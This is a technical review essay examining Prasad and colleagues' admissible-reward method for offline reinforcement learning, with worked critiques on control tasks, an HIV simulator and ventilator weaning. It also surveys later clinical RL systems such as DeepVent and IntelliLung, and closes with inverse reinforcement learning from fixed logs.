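In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Acrobot, a two-link arm must swing its free end above a set height. For both tasks, Prasad and colleagues trained an expert with a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. For the HIV simulator, they trained the expert on the simulator's own reward.

Prasad and colleagues then recorded trajectories, 1,000 for each control task, from a randomised version of each expert, which usually chose the actions it rated highly but sometimes chose others. Each candidate reward had three features. They swept over the possible weights, trained a policy for each set of weights and ran the tests.

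To mimic a designer drawing up a shortlist, they tightened the thresholds until exactly three sets of weights remained for each task.

| Task | Features, in order | Admitted weights | Δ_c | Δ_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position, velocity, goal reached | (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Acrobot | Cosine of first link's angle, its angular velocity, goal reached | (−0.2, 0, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.2, 0), (−0.2, −0.2, 0.6) | 1.10 | 0.29 |
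| HIV | Virus count, immune cells, drugs | (0, 0.4, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.4, −0.4) | 1.20 | 0.28 |

The paper gives two accounts of how the thresholds were chosen. According to the text, Δ_e was made as small as possible and Δ_c was left large, so that policies could depart from the expert where necessary. According to the table's caption, a small Δ_c was chosen first, and then the Δ_e it required. The values seem to fit the second account better, although a ratio of 1.10 is hard to interpret without knowing what constant, if any, was added to the rewards.

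Prasad and colleagues conclude that admitted rewards cluster near the true ones. This is broadly right for the larger sets they plotted at looser thresholds, which mostly put positive weight on the goal or on immune cells. The shortlists support the conclusion less well. The goal feature is +1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, so weights of (0, 0, 1) make the same policies optimal as the expert's own reward, yet these weights are missing from both control-task shortlists. The 2019 version of the paper did list them for Mountain Car, but it defined the tests differently, and none of its nine shortlisted rewards appears among the nine from 2020.

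### Are the odd weights a form of shaping?

The third Mountain Car reward, (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), puts a negative weight on velocity. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this weight acts as reward shaping, because the car has to reverse up the left-hand slope before it can climb the right-hand one. A reward for moving left could help it learn to reverse first.

The task's equations allow a partial check. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation, the car's position x changes at each step by exactly its new velocity v, except when it hits a wall. Without discounting, the velocities therefore add up to the distance between start and finish:

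$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = x_T - x_0$$

This term rewards the car for rolling left and subtracts the same amount when it returns. Every run from the same start to the same finish therefore gets the same total from the term, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does.

However, Prasad and colleagues applied a quantile transform to velocity, which rescales each value according to its rank among the others. A slow roll to the left and a fast run to the right no longer cancel, so the velocity term may change which policy is best. The positive weight on position isn't strictly shaping either. It rewards the car for being far to the right at every step, not for getting there, and it discourages the reversing that the negative velocity weight is supposed to encourage.

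For Acrobot, they interpret the negative weights on the first link's position in the same way, as a reward for lifting the link away from its resting position. That is plausible, but (−0.8, −0.2, 0) gives no weight to reaching the goal, so the link's position replaces the goal as the objective.

Shaping is meant to make learning faster, but Prasad and colleagues don't report how quickly a learner solves each task with and without these terms.

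### Two repairs to an HIV reward

The simulated treatment comes from *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (Ernst, Stan and colleagues, 2006). Every five days, a patient receives one of two types of drug, both or neither. The drugs have side effects, so the aim is for the immune system to control the virus without them. Under the schedule Ernst and colleagues learned, the patient takes drugs for about 380 days, with breaks, and then stops for good.

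Written as a reward instead of a cost, their objective is

$$R = -0.1\,V + 1000\,E - 9800\,d_1 - 180\,d_2$$

where V is the number of free virus particles per millilitre, E is the number of immune cells that target the virus, and d₁ and d₂ are 1 when the patient takes the corresponding drug and 0 otherwise. Prasad and colleagues combine the drugs into one feature, c₁d₁ + c₂d₂, and rescale E. They say that they chose the constants so that weights of (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4) reproduce the original reward.

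They ran the search for twenty rounds from two flawed guesses, with Δ_c = 2.0 and Δ_e = 0.8. These thresholds are loose because the lower bound has to reach only 20% of the estimate. One guess weighted all three features equally, with signs based on medical knowledge to reward less virus, more immune cells and fewer drugs. The other rewarded only immune cells.

| Guess | Weights after the search | Distance to (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4), before and after | Distance to (−0.1, 0.5, −0.4), before and after |
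|---|---|---|---|
| (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | (−0.11, 0.57, −0.32) | 0.79, 0.72 | 0.29, 0.11 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.14, 0.83, −0.04) | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.49 |

Both repairs move a little towards the stated weights, but the drug weight ends up with the wrong sign each time. In the second repair, that weight starts at zero and moves away from 0.4.

The paper doesn't give the values or signs of c₁ and c₂. If the drug weight is +0.4, both constants must be negative, because the original reward penalizes drugs. A negative weight would then reward the policy for giving drugs, and the designer's "medical knowledge" would be backwards. But Prasad and colleagues describe the −0.04 in the second repair as an appropriate penalty on drugs, which requires positive constants and a true weight of −0.4. A sign error in the stated weights seems the most likely explanation. The last column of the table shows the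 distances under that assumption, which make the first repair look much better.

With the corrected weights, the true reward is 0.29 from the first guess, while the reward the search returned is 0.33 away. So either the search did not find the nearest admissible reward, or the true reward is not admissible at these thresholds, which means the tests reject the reward that the expert was trained on.

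The distance between two sets of weights may be a poor guide to how differently the resulting policies treat patients. In the model, a patient in the healthy steady state has about 353,000 of the relevant immune cells per millilitre, compared with 24 in the unhealthy one. Under the original reward, that difference adds about 353 million per five-day period, while taking both drugs subtracts 9,980. Unless Prasad and colleagues rescaled the features further, almost any reward with a sizeable weight on immune cells would depend mainly on the immune cell count. They report the repaired weights but not how the resulting policies treated simulated patients.

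The 2019 version contains the same two repairs, to two decimal places, although its thresholds and both tests were different. A randomised search would be unlikely to produce such closely matching results twice, so these figures may predate the corrected definitions.

### Why moving closer to the truth is expected here

Moving from outside a convex set to its nearest point brings you closer to every point in the set. So if the admissible set is convex and contains the true reward, an exact search from any rejected guess will find a reward closer to the true one than the guess was.

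The design of the experiments makes it likely that the true reward is in the admissible set. The expert learned to maximise this reward, so past behaviour should be nearly optimal under it, apart from the added randomness. Most of the logged actions are the ones the expert prefers, which makes the expert's policy easier to evaluate. In the HIV task, the features can express the true reward exactly.

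Improvement under these conditions is a reasonable check that the method works, but it is much weaker evidence that the search would find what a hospital's clinicians care about. If the features miss some of the clinicians' aims, the search would move the designer's weights towards whatever reward makes the logged behaviour look best.

### Forty-two seconds per round

With three features, a designer hardly needs a search. All the shortlisted weights are multiples of 0.2, and a grid with that spacing has only 102 points. As Prasad and colleagues point out, the designer could test them all and choose the admitted one closest to the original guess. With ten features, the same grid would have 28,004 points. Testing them all would take nearly two weeks at 42 seconds each, which is about how long one round of the search takes.

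In the 2019 version, they timed the search with more features. A round took 41.7 seconds with 3 features and 42.7 seconds with 100, and never more than 43 seconds in between. They attribute this to the optimisation in step 3, whose running time depends on the number of constraints, not the number of features.

The additional features were random noise, however, and the test measured only time per round, not how many rounds a search with 100 meaningful features would need or whether it would find admissible weights. More features could make admissible weights harder to find, because the evaluability test adds up a deduction for every feature with a nonzero weight, and the range of the noise, as printed, grows in proportion to the number of features. With 100 features and twenty rounds, the noise on each weight could be as large as 447.

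## Weaning patients from mechanical ventilation

A mechanical ventilator supports or replaces a patient's breathing through a tube in the airway. *Weaning* means getting the patient off the ventilator, and *extubation* is the removal of the tube. Patients who stay on a ventilator too long are more likely to develop pneumonia, delirium and drug dependence. If clinicians remove the tube too early, they may have to reinsert it within two or three days. Reinsertion is distressing and can lengthen the stay.

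Before extubating, clinicians check that the underlying illness has improved and that the patient is alert enough, then run breathing trials with little or no help from the ventilator. They don't agree on the best protocol, and they tend to delay extubation. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues tried to learn a protocol from past records in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017). Their trouble with the reward led to the later work on admissible rewards.

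### A reward with seven constants

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The experiment included adults who had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator and later left hospital alive, with 1,800 admissions for training and 664 for testing. Each time step lasted ten minutes. Each of the eight actions combined a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four levels of sedation.

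The reward had seven constants, set by hand. It favoured vital signs within a normal range and penalised sudden changes in them of more than 20%. It also penalised time on the ventilator and reintubation. A successful extubation earned a large bonus, minus a fixed penalty for each readiness criterion the patient didn't meet. The criteria, such as a blood oxygen saturation of at least 88%, came from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania.

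The learned policy matched the hospital's ventilator decisions in roughly 85% of steps. A rule that always left the ventilator as it was would probably do better, matching about 99% of them, because the training admissions average more than 800 steps each and clinicians usually turn a ventilator on or off only a few times per stay.

They also grouped the test admissions by how often clinicians' decisions differed from the policy. Patients whose treatment matched it completely had no reintubations, and reintubations became more common as disagreement grew. As with the sepsis policies of Tan and colleagues, part of this pattern may reflect which patients were harder to treat.

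Prasad and colleagues said in 2017 that their results were quite sensitive to the relative weights in the reward. They called for a more principled way to design the reward before hospitals used such a policy.

### The penalties as described and as printed

In the 2020 study, Prasad and colleagues simplified the problem. The steps were now an hour long, and the only action was to have the ventilator on or off. The state still had 32 features, including age, ventilator settings, vital signs, sedatives, hours on the ventilator so far and the number of reintubations. They used 6,883 MIMIC-III admissions of patients who were successfully discharged after ventilation, 3,000 for training and 3,883 for testing.

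Three weights replaced the seven constants. According to the text, they apply to:

- a penalty for more than 48 hours on the ventilator
- a penalty for reintubation after unsuccessful weaning
- a penalty for abnormal vital signs while the patient is off the ventilator.

The printed formulas are different:

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}-\min\big(0,\;\tanh 0.1(D_t-48)\big)\cdot\mathbb{1}[a_t=1]\\[4pt] -\mathbb{1}[\,N_{t'}>N_t \text{ for some } t'>t\,]\cdot\mathbb{1}[a_t=0]\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{v\in V}\mathbb{1}[\,v<v_{\min}\text{ or }v<v_{\max}\,]\cdot\mathbb{1}[a_t=0]\end{pmatrix}$$

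Here D is the number of consecutive hours on the ventilator, N is the number of reintubations so far, and V is the set of ventilator settings and vital signs. The action a is 1 when the ventilator is on.

In the first line, the tanh is negative before hour 48, so the feature is positive and rewards ventilation. After hour 48, the feature is zero. Replacing "min" with "max" gives the penalty in the description.

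| Hours on the ventilator | Feature as printed | Feature with "max" |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.83 |
| 72 | 0 | −0.98 |

The third line has a similar problem, because it counts any value below the upper limit as abnormal and any value above it as normal. If the normal range for heart rate were 60 to 100, a rate of 80 would incur the penalty and a rate of 150 would not. The second inequality should presumably be v > v_max.

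The formulas are probably misprinted, since only the descriptions make clinical sense. But Prasad and colleagues' 2019 version has the same formulas, and the sign of the duration feature changes how we should interpret the results.

The reintubation penalty matches its description, but it oddly penalises a failed attempt off the ventilator more the longer it lasts. The penalty applies to every hour off the ventilator before a later reintubation, so a patient who goes back on after two hours incurs it twice, and one who manages thirty hours incurs it thirty times. It also depends on what happens later in the stay, whereas rewards in the standard model must depend only on the current step and the next state.

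### The admitted rewards favour longer ventilation

With Δ_c = 1.8 and Δ_e = 0.4, Prasad and colleagues found that many rewards passed both tests. The admitted weights on the duration penalty clustered at large negative values. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward for keeping patients on the ventilator beyond 48 hours. Prasad and colleagues interpret this as a sign of clinicians' caution, the bias they expected to find.

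This interpretation assumes that the code followed the description rather than the printed formula. Under that formula, a negative duration weight would penalise ventilation during the first 48 hours, creating the opposite bias, towards early weaning.

The cluster may also have a simpler cause. If all three features are penalties, any reward with only positive weights gives every policy a value of zero or less, and the consistency test doesn't work for negative values. Only rewards with at least one negative weight could then pass, regardless of clinicians' attitude to weaning. Prasad and colleagues may have added a constant to avoid this, as they did on their two-dimensional map, but they don't report one for the ventilator data.

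In the 2019 version, Prasad and colleagues reported a different cluster, at large weights on the penalty for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. The change isn't surprising, since the two versions defined the tests differently. But they interpreted the new cluster as a sign of clinicians' caution too, so their conclusion stayed the same even though the evidence for it had changed.

Even if the cluster is real, clinicians may not have wanted longer ventilation. Every patient in the log left hospital alive, and clinicians presumably meant to get them breathing on their own. The tests select rewards under which past treatment scores well, and a reward for long ventilation can pass if clinicians kept patients on ventilators for other reasons.

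### Repairing a reward that only penalises duration

Prasad and colleagues then ran their search from (1, 0, 0), a reward that penalises only long ventilation. The search returned (0.72, 0.14, 0.14). They say the new penalties make the policy tend to avoid premature extubation without simply rewarding long stays on the ventilator.

The repaired weights are far from the admitted cluster because the duration weight is still large and positive. They might belong to a smaller group of admitted rewards elsewhere, but Prasad and colleagues don't report running the two tests on them.

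If the duration feature is the penalty in the description, with "max" in place of "min", the repaired reward would encourage waiting during the first 48 hours. Keeping a patient on the ventilator in that period incurs no penalty, while taking an unready patient off incurs a penalty of up to 0.14 an hour for abnormal vital signs and another 0.14 if reintubation follows.

By hour 53, the penalty for another hour on the ventilator is 0.72 × tanh(0.5), or about 0.33. The penalty for an hour off it is at most 0.28, even if every vital sign is abnormal and the patient is certain to need reintubation. Reintubation also restarts the count of consecutive hours, so the next 48 hours on the ventilator carry no penalty. The best policy for this reward would therefore take every patient off the ventilator by hour 53, however ill they were. A policy learned from the log might not do exactly this, but the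 reward does little to discourage premature extubation after the second day.

A designer who started from equal weights would get (0.24, 0.51, 0.25), which doesn't have this problem because the penalty for an hour on the ventilator is at most 0.24, while the penalty for an hour off before a reintubation is at least 0.51.

The search repaired (0, 0, 1) by changing it to (0.15, −0.21, 0.66). The negative second weight rewards hours off the ventilator that end in reintubation. A clinician would probably reject that immediately, but neither test checks whether the weights' signs make medical sense.

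### Changes in effective sample size

To see whether the repairs made policies easier to evaluate, Prasad and colleagues compared effective sample sizes before and after the search. They shortened the test admissions to about 20 steps each. The table also shows the figures they gave in 2019.

| Starting weights | Repaired weights (2020) | Effective sample size, 2020 | Effective sample size, 2019 |
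|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | 8 → 14 | 2.0 → 13.3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.07, 0.77, 0.16) | 304 → 352 | 24.6 → 32.7 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.15, −0.21, 0.66) | 32 → 37 | 113.1 → 119.1 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | 16 → 33 | 79.9 → 95.6 |

The effective sample size goes up every time, which is the method's aim. But 14 is only about 0.4% of the 3,883 test admissions, and even 352 is only about 9%. An estimate based on the equivalent of 14 patients would provide little information about reintubation, let alone rarer harms.

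The starting reward matters much more than the repair. In the 2020 version, the starting figures range from 8 to 304, while no repair much more than doubles the figure. The 2019 version ranks the starting rewards differently, although it uses the same features, data split and trajectory length. With equal weights, for example, the starting figure is 79.9 in one version and 16 in the other. The 2019 formula for importance weights leaves out earlier decisions, which may explain part of the difference. Prasad and colleagues don't discuss this, and they don't report repeated runs that would show whether a change from 32 to 37 is more than noise.

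A higher effective sample size doesn't mean a better policy. The second and third starting rewards penalise only hours off the ventilator, so under them no policy scores better than keeping every patient on it indefinitely. Nobody would want to use that policy, but it could match many 20-hour stretches of the log in which clinicians left the ventilator on.

For the ventilator task, Prasad and colleagues report admitted weights, repaired weights and effective sample sizes. They don't report an estimated value or lower bound for any learned policy, or whether it would have led to fewer reintubations or shorter stays. In contrast, *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, a study of sepsis treatment, compares a 95% lower bound for the learned policy with the average reward under clinicians. Prasad and colleagues' admissible set is meant to make that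 kind of comparison possible.

### Problems with the records themselves

Even a perfect search would be limited by the hospital data it uses. Prasad and colleagues (2017) left out patients who died, reasoning that death in intensive care usually has causes that better weaning wouldn't change. This is reasonable for many patients, but it also removes deaths that early extubation contributed to. Suppose clinicians extubate 100 patients early. Eighty recover without trouble, ten need the tube again and survive, and ten die. With the deaths removed, the data show 90 patients, a reintubation rate of 11% and no deaths, so early extubation looks safer than it was.

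Clinicians also know things that aren't in the log. Prasad and colleagues mention, for instance, that the charts may not show when a patient is too weak to protect their airway. Clinicians will keep that patient on the ventilator, while a patient with similar records but a strong cough comes off and does well. From the log alone, it then looks as if both could have come off. Importance sampling can't correct for this because it compares patients only on what was recorded. A policy that stays close to practice relies on such comparisons for fewer decisions, but those decisions can still be wrong.

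Importance sampling also requires the probability that clinicians would have taken each action, and Prasad and colleagues don't describe how they estimated it for the ventilator data. Small errors in this estimate compound with each decision. If clinicians choose an action 90% of the time and the analyst estimates 85%, the importance weight of a trajectory with 20 such decisions is about three times too large.

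Differences between clinicians make this worse. Suppose half always extubate early and half always wait, and each patient has the same clinician for five decisions where the two groups disagree. A policy of always extubating early matches half of the trajectories, so each of those should have a weight of 2. An analyst who assumes that every decision is an independent 50/50 choice would use a weight of 2⁵ = 32, and the estimated value would be sixteen times too large. Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes this simple case, but not one where the groups also treat different kinds of patients.

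Another objection to comparing a reward with average practice is that the average includes the worst clinicians as well as the best. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling the differences between clinicians, so that a policy could learn from the better ones. The analyst would then need to identify the better clinicians from records in which some see sicker patients than others.

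The last worry is that the method preserves the caution it was supposed to reduce. Prasad and colleagues wanted to penalise prolonged ventilation, yet the rewards that met their consistency threshold mostly favour it. A looser threshold would help, since the search starts from the designer's own weights and need not go all the way to weights that match clinicians' behaviour. But we can't tell from the log how much to loosen the threshold. As Prasad and colleagues noted in 2017, a successful extubation at hour 60 shows only that the patient was ready by hour 60. The patient might have been ready at hour 40, or might have needed the extra 20 hours.

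### How far to trust estimates from health records

Researchers had raised similar doubts about evaluation before the 2020 study. In *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) describe work by Jagannatha and colleagues, who examined the limits of standard off-policy evaluation on the same weaning problem and discussed ways to make it more useful in clinics. In *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024) propose an evaluation method based on matching and argue that poor interpretability has held back clinical adoption of earlier systems.

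Many recent studies use *fitted Q evaluation* instead of importance sampling. It trains a model to predict the long-run reward of the new policy, using the logged rewards and the action the policy would take next. This avoids multiplying long chains of probabilities. However, the model still has to extrapolate the outcomes of actions that clinicians rarely took.

The way researchers divide time into steps can also mislead a learning algorithm. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined cases where an intensive-care patient's blood glucose measurement led to a change of insulin dose within the same time interval. Grouping the records reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs, so the measurement that prompted a change looked like its result. The same could happen in an hourly weaning log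 if a good blood test at 10:20 leads to extubation at 10:40.

Frost and colleagues then trained policies on a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. Policies trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician that had produced the data, but fitted Q evaluation on the grouped data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With the original timings, its predictions were reasonably accurate. We can't apply those numbers directly to weaning, because insulin is a different problem from ventilation and the simulator set the times between decisions at random. But they are a reason to be suspicious of large improvements found only in grouped records.

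### Later ventilator systems

Later researchers have mostly moved from studying when to extubate to studying how to set the ventilator. They generally write the reward by hand and rely on the learning algorithm to keep the policy close to the data.

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepVent, a system that chooses the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out, and the oxygen concentration every four hours for up to 72 hours. The final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. At earlier steps, the reward is the change in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how far a patient's readings are from healthy values.

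As printed, the formula subtracts the old score from the new one, so the reward is positive when a patient gets sicker. This may be another misprint, but it would matter a lot if it were in the code. DeepVent uses a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward 17 steps away counts for only about 0.8% of its size. At the first decision, the discounted difference between the rewards for survival and death is therefore about 0.015. If the score had a range of 40 points, a single-point change at that step would change the reward by 0.025.

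DeepVent uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Its recommendations mostly stayed in the ranges clinicians used. A version without this adjustment often recommended breath volumes above 15 ml per kilogram, when the usual range is 4 to 8.

Counting only the survival reward, DeepVent had an estimated value of 0.743, against 0.502 for physicians and 0.572 for a model trained to imitate them. An imitator shouldn't do much better than the people it copies, so the size of DeepVent's improvement may be overstated. The physicians' figure came directly from recorded outcomes and the others from fitted Q evaluation, so some of the gap may come from the difference in method. Kondrup and colleagues describe their results as estimates and recommend testing in a clinic or simulator.

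In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that death is a poor measure of ventilator treatment because it depends so much on the underlying disease. They worked with clinicians on a reward based on *ventilator-free days*, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient is alive and off the ventilator. A patient who comes off on day 10 and stays well has 18 such days. If the same patient is reintubated on day 12, the count is only 2, and a patient who dies on the ventilator has none. Because this one number reflects long ventilation, reintubation and death, there is no need to discard patients who died.

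The reward also includes the weighted share of seven readings that are within safe ranges, minus 1 for each hour on the ventilator. These two terms cancel when every reading is safe, so the preference for a short stay must come mainly from the ventilator-free days.

Yousuf and colleagues, however, add that bonus at every hourly step, so longer stays include it more times. Without discounting, the total is proportional to 2 × 26 = 52 for two days of ventilation and 14 × 14 = 196 for fourteen. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they report for one of their algorithms, the total peaks at about a week. They argue that the bonus doesn't encourage long stays because it falls to zero by the end of the month, but by this calculation it might. In their data, higher estimated values still went with shorter stays (a correlation of −0.33), possibly because hours outside the safe ranges add up.

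To keep the policy close to clinical practice, they first limited it to actions clinicians had used. Six ventilator settings, divided into ranges, gave 26,880 combinations, of which clinicians had used only 1,870. The policy could still give one patient a treatment that clinicians had used only for a very different patient. In the three-action example, C would remain available because it appears ten times in the log.

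They then compared three algorithms on records of 12,572 patients from Europe and the United States. Coverage in the table measures how typical the policy's actions are for the patient's state, and higher numbers mean the actions are closer to the data.

| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not given |
| Implicit Q-learning | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −5.42 | −28.53 |
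| EDAC (an ensemble method) | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Yousuf and colleagues expect clinicians to prefer the policy in the second row because it departs least from current practice. They also warn that fitted Q evaluation can overestimate values when a policy moves far from the data. The other two policies have higher estimated values but are further from the data, so they may not be better.

Their results also show why comparing overall patterns of treatment, as the DeepVent study does, isn't enough. Two policies recommended a similar overall spread of breath volumes, but their coverage scores for that setting were −11.77 and −167.77, because the second recommended ordinary volumes for the wrong patients.

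### Leaving most decisions to clinicians

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, take a more direct approach to keeping the learned policy close to past practice. Their pipeline, PROP-RL, learns when hospital patients who need extra oxygen should get drugs that remove excess fluid. It doesn't deal with ventilation. The reward is +100 if the patient is discharged alive and −100 if they die.

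They sorted patients into 60 states and estimated how often clinicians gave the drugs in each. The learning algorithm avoided actions that clinicians were unlikely to choose or whose effects were very uncertain. In 36 states, the choice made little difference to the expected outcome, so the final policy left it to clinicians. In another 22, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did, so it departed clearly from usual practice in only two.

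They trained the policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. Among patients who passed through either of the two states, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2% (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points). A doctor can examine two specific recommendations much more easily than a complete treatment policy. But the estimate comes from past records, so an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients could explain the reduction.

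Lee and colleagues also checked their estimate of the behaviour policy. It implied a death rate of 6.2% in the test year, the same as the actual rate. This check would catch a large change in practice between the two periods, but an average can be correct even when the probabilities for individual states are wrong.

### Few tests on patients

More recent ventilator studies have added other safeguards. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, estimate the uncertainty of each recommendation so that their system can be more cautious with unfamiliar patients. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the patient's earlier history to conservative Q-learning and tests the policy on simulated patients, or "digital twins". A simulator can predict the effects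 of actions that clinicians rarely took, but the accuracy of its predictions depends on how well it models the lungs.

Liu and colleagues (2024) found lower estimated mortality with personalised ventilator settings and called for prospective trials, which are still rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their models prospectively on people, two had used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data. In 2025, Yousuf and colleagues announced plans to start a prospective study of IntelliLung later that year in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland.

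## Inferring the rewards that explain logged behaviour

The designers of those ventilator systems mostly wrote their rewards by hand. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an analyst instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In a hospital, this might reveal what clinicians were trying to achieve without asking them to put it into numbers.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the policy always takes action a₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state and for every other action a,

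$$P_{a_1}V^\pi \;\ge\; P_a V^\pi$$

Each side is the average value of the next state if the person takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the usual condition for an optimal policy. The current reward cancels because it is the same for every action.

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, always satisfies the condition because it gives every state the same value. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore add a second criterion, so that the chosen reward clearly separates desired policies from undesired ones.

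A bigger log doesn't remove the ambiguity, because many rewards would explain the expert's policy even if the analyst knew it exactly. Those rewards could lead to different behaviour in a new setting. Watching the expert in other environments can help, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to choose those environments, but an analyst with a fixed log can't make new observations.

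### Three assumptions about the same clinicians

In the three-action example, clinicians chose A and B in 49.5% of episodes each and C in 1%. A policy that mixes actions is optimal only if every action it uses is tied for best. A is worth w₁, B is worth w₂ and C is worth 0.6(w₁ + w₂). These values are equal only if both weights are zero, so the clinicians' behaviour is exactly optimal only under a reward that makes every policy equally good.

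We could assume instead that people usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. In the *softmax* model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(reward/β), where a larger β means more randomness. A and B are equally common, so the two features must have equal weights. A is 49.5 times as common as C, so its reward must be higher by β ln 49.5, or about 3.9β. But with equal weights, C's reward is 1.2 times A's, so A's can only be higher if both weights are negative. Under this model, then, both features are harmful, and clinicians avoid C because it has more of them in total. If the designer requires non-negative weights, the best fit is zero for both.

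The third option, the tolerance that Huang and colleagues allow, doesn't specify how clinicians choose among the alternatives. In the table, the absolute values of the nonzero weights must sum to one.

| Assumption about clinicians | Weights that fit | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | (0, 0) only | Any |
| Softmax | (−0.5, −0.5) only | A or B |
| Within 0.2 of optimal | First weight 0.299 to 0.701, or −0.699 to −0.301, with the second weight of the same sign | A, B or C, depending on the weights |

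These results come from the same thousand episodes. The softmax model treats C's rarity as evidence that C is bad, but the tolerance doesn't.

### An inner set and an outer set

Most early research on these sets of rewards let the learner explore the environment and query the expert. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies what an analyst can recover from fixed logs. It considers problems with finitely many states and actions and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The analyst has one log from the expert and another from a policy that may try other actions. The coverage assumption is that, wherever the expert goes, the second policy sometimes takes the expert's action. A log from the expert alone can serve as both logs.

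Earlier definitions required the expert to be optimal in every state, even states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues only require that no policy earns more in total from the starting state. But checking this still involves comparing the expert's actions with alternatives, and the logs may contain no evidence about where those alternatives lead. They therefore define two sets:

- The *inner set* contains rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model that agrees with the logged part of the environment.
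- The *outer set* contains rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model.

The true set of rewards lies between these two sets. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter sets can be learned from the logs. If the logs cover every action in every state, the two sets are the same.

For example, suppose clinicians always keep a certain kind of patient on the ventilator for another hour, so the log doesn't show what happens when such a patient is taken off. Under a proposed reward, following the clinicians is worth 5 in total. After taking the patient off, the rest of the stay could be worth anything from 0 to 4, depending on how the patient responds. Whether the proposed reward can explain the clinicians' choice then depends on the immediate reward it gives for taking the patient off.

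| Immediate reward for taking the patient off | Possible total | Where the proposed reward belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | Inner and outer sets |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | Outer set only |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | Neither set |

### Pessimism about which rewards belong

Actions that appear only a few times in the log are also a problem, because IRLO, the first of their two algorithms, estimates transition probabilities by counting and treats the estimates as exact. If only ten patients received an alternative treatment and most of them happened to do badly, IRLO could wrongly rate the expert's choice as better.

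The second algorithm, PIRLO, considers every transition model within a margin of error of the estimates. A reward enters the inner set only if the lowest value of the expert's action across these models is at least as high as the highest value of every alternative. A reward leaves the outer set only if the highest value of the expert's action is below the lowest value of some alternative. With high probability, the inner set then contains only rewards that make the expert optimal, and the outer set contains all such rewards. PIRLO therefore applies *pessimism* to whether a reward belongs in a set, whereas most batch learners apply it to the values of actions.

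The two sides of each comparison may use different transition models, although only one model can be true. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger than necessary, but it lets PIRLO check a proposed reward in polynomial time.

Returning an empty inner set and an outer set of all possible rewards would also satisfy the guarantee, so Lazzati and colleagues prove that PIRLO's sets approach the best learnable ones as the logs grow. For accuracy κ and failure probability δ, the number of trajectories needed from the second policy is at most about

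$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)\,\big(\ln(1/\delta)+S_{\max}\big)}{\kappa^2}\left(H^3 Z+\frac{H^6}{\rho_{\min}}\right)$$

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on κ. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the policy can reach. S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. ρ_min is its smallest chance of reaching any combination on the expert's path. IRLO needs only the H³Z part, so the extra guarantee costs the H⁶ term. For episodes of 20 steps, H⁶ is 64 million. The real requirement may be much lower, since Lazzati and colleagues haven't proved a matching lower bound.

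The expert's log can be much smaller, because the analyst only has to see each state on the expert's path once. If the rarest state appears in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing it.

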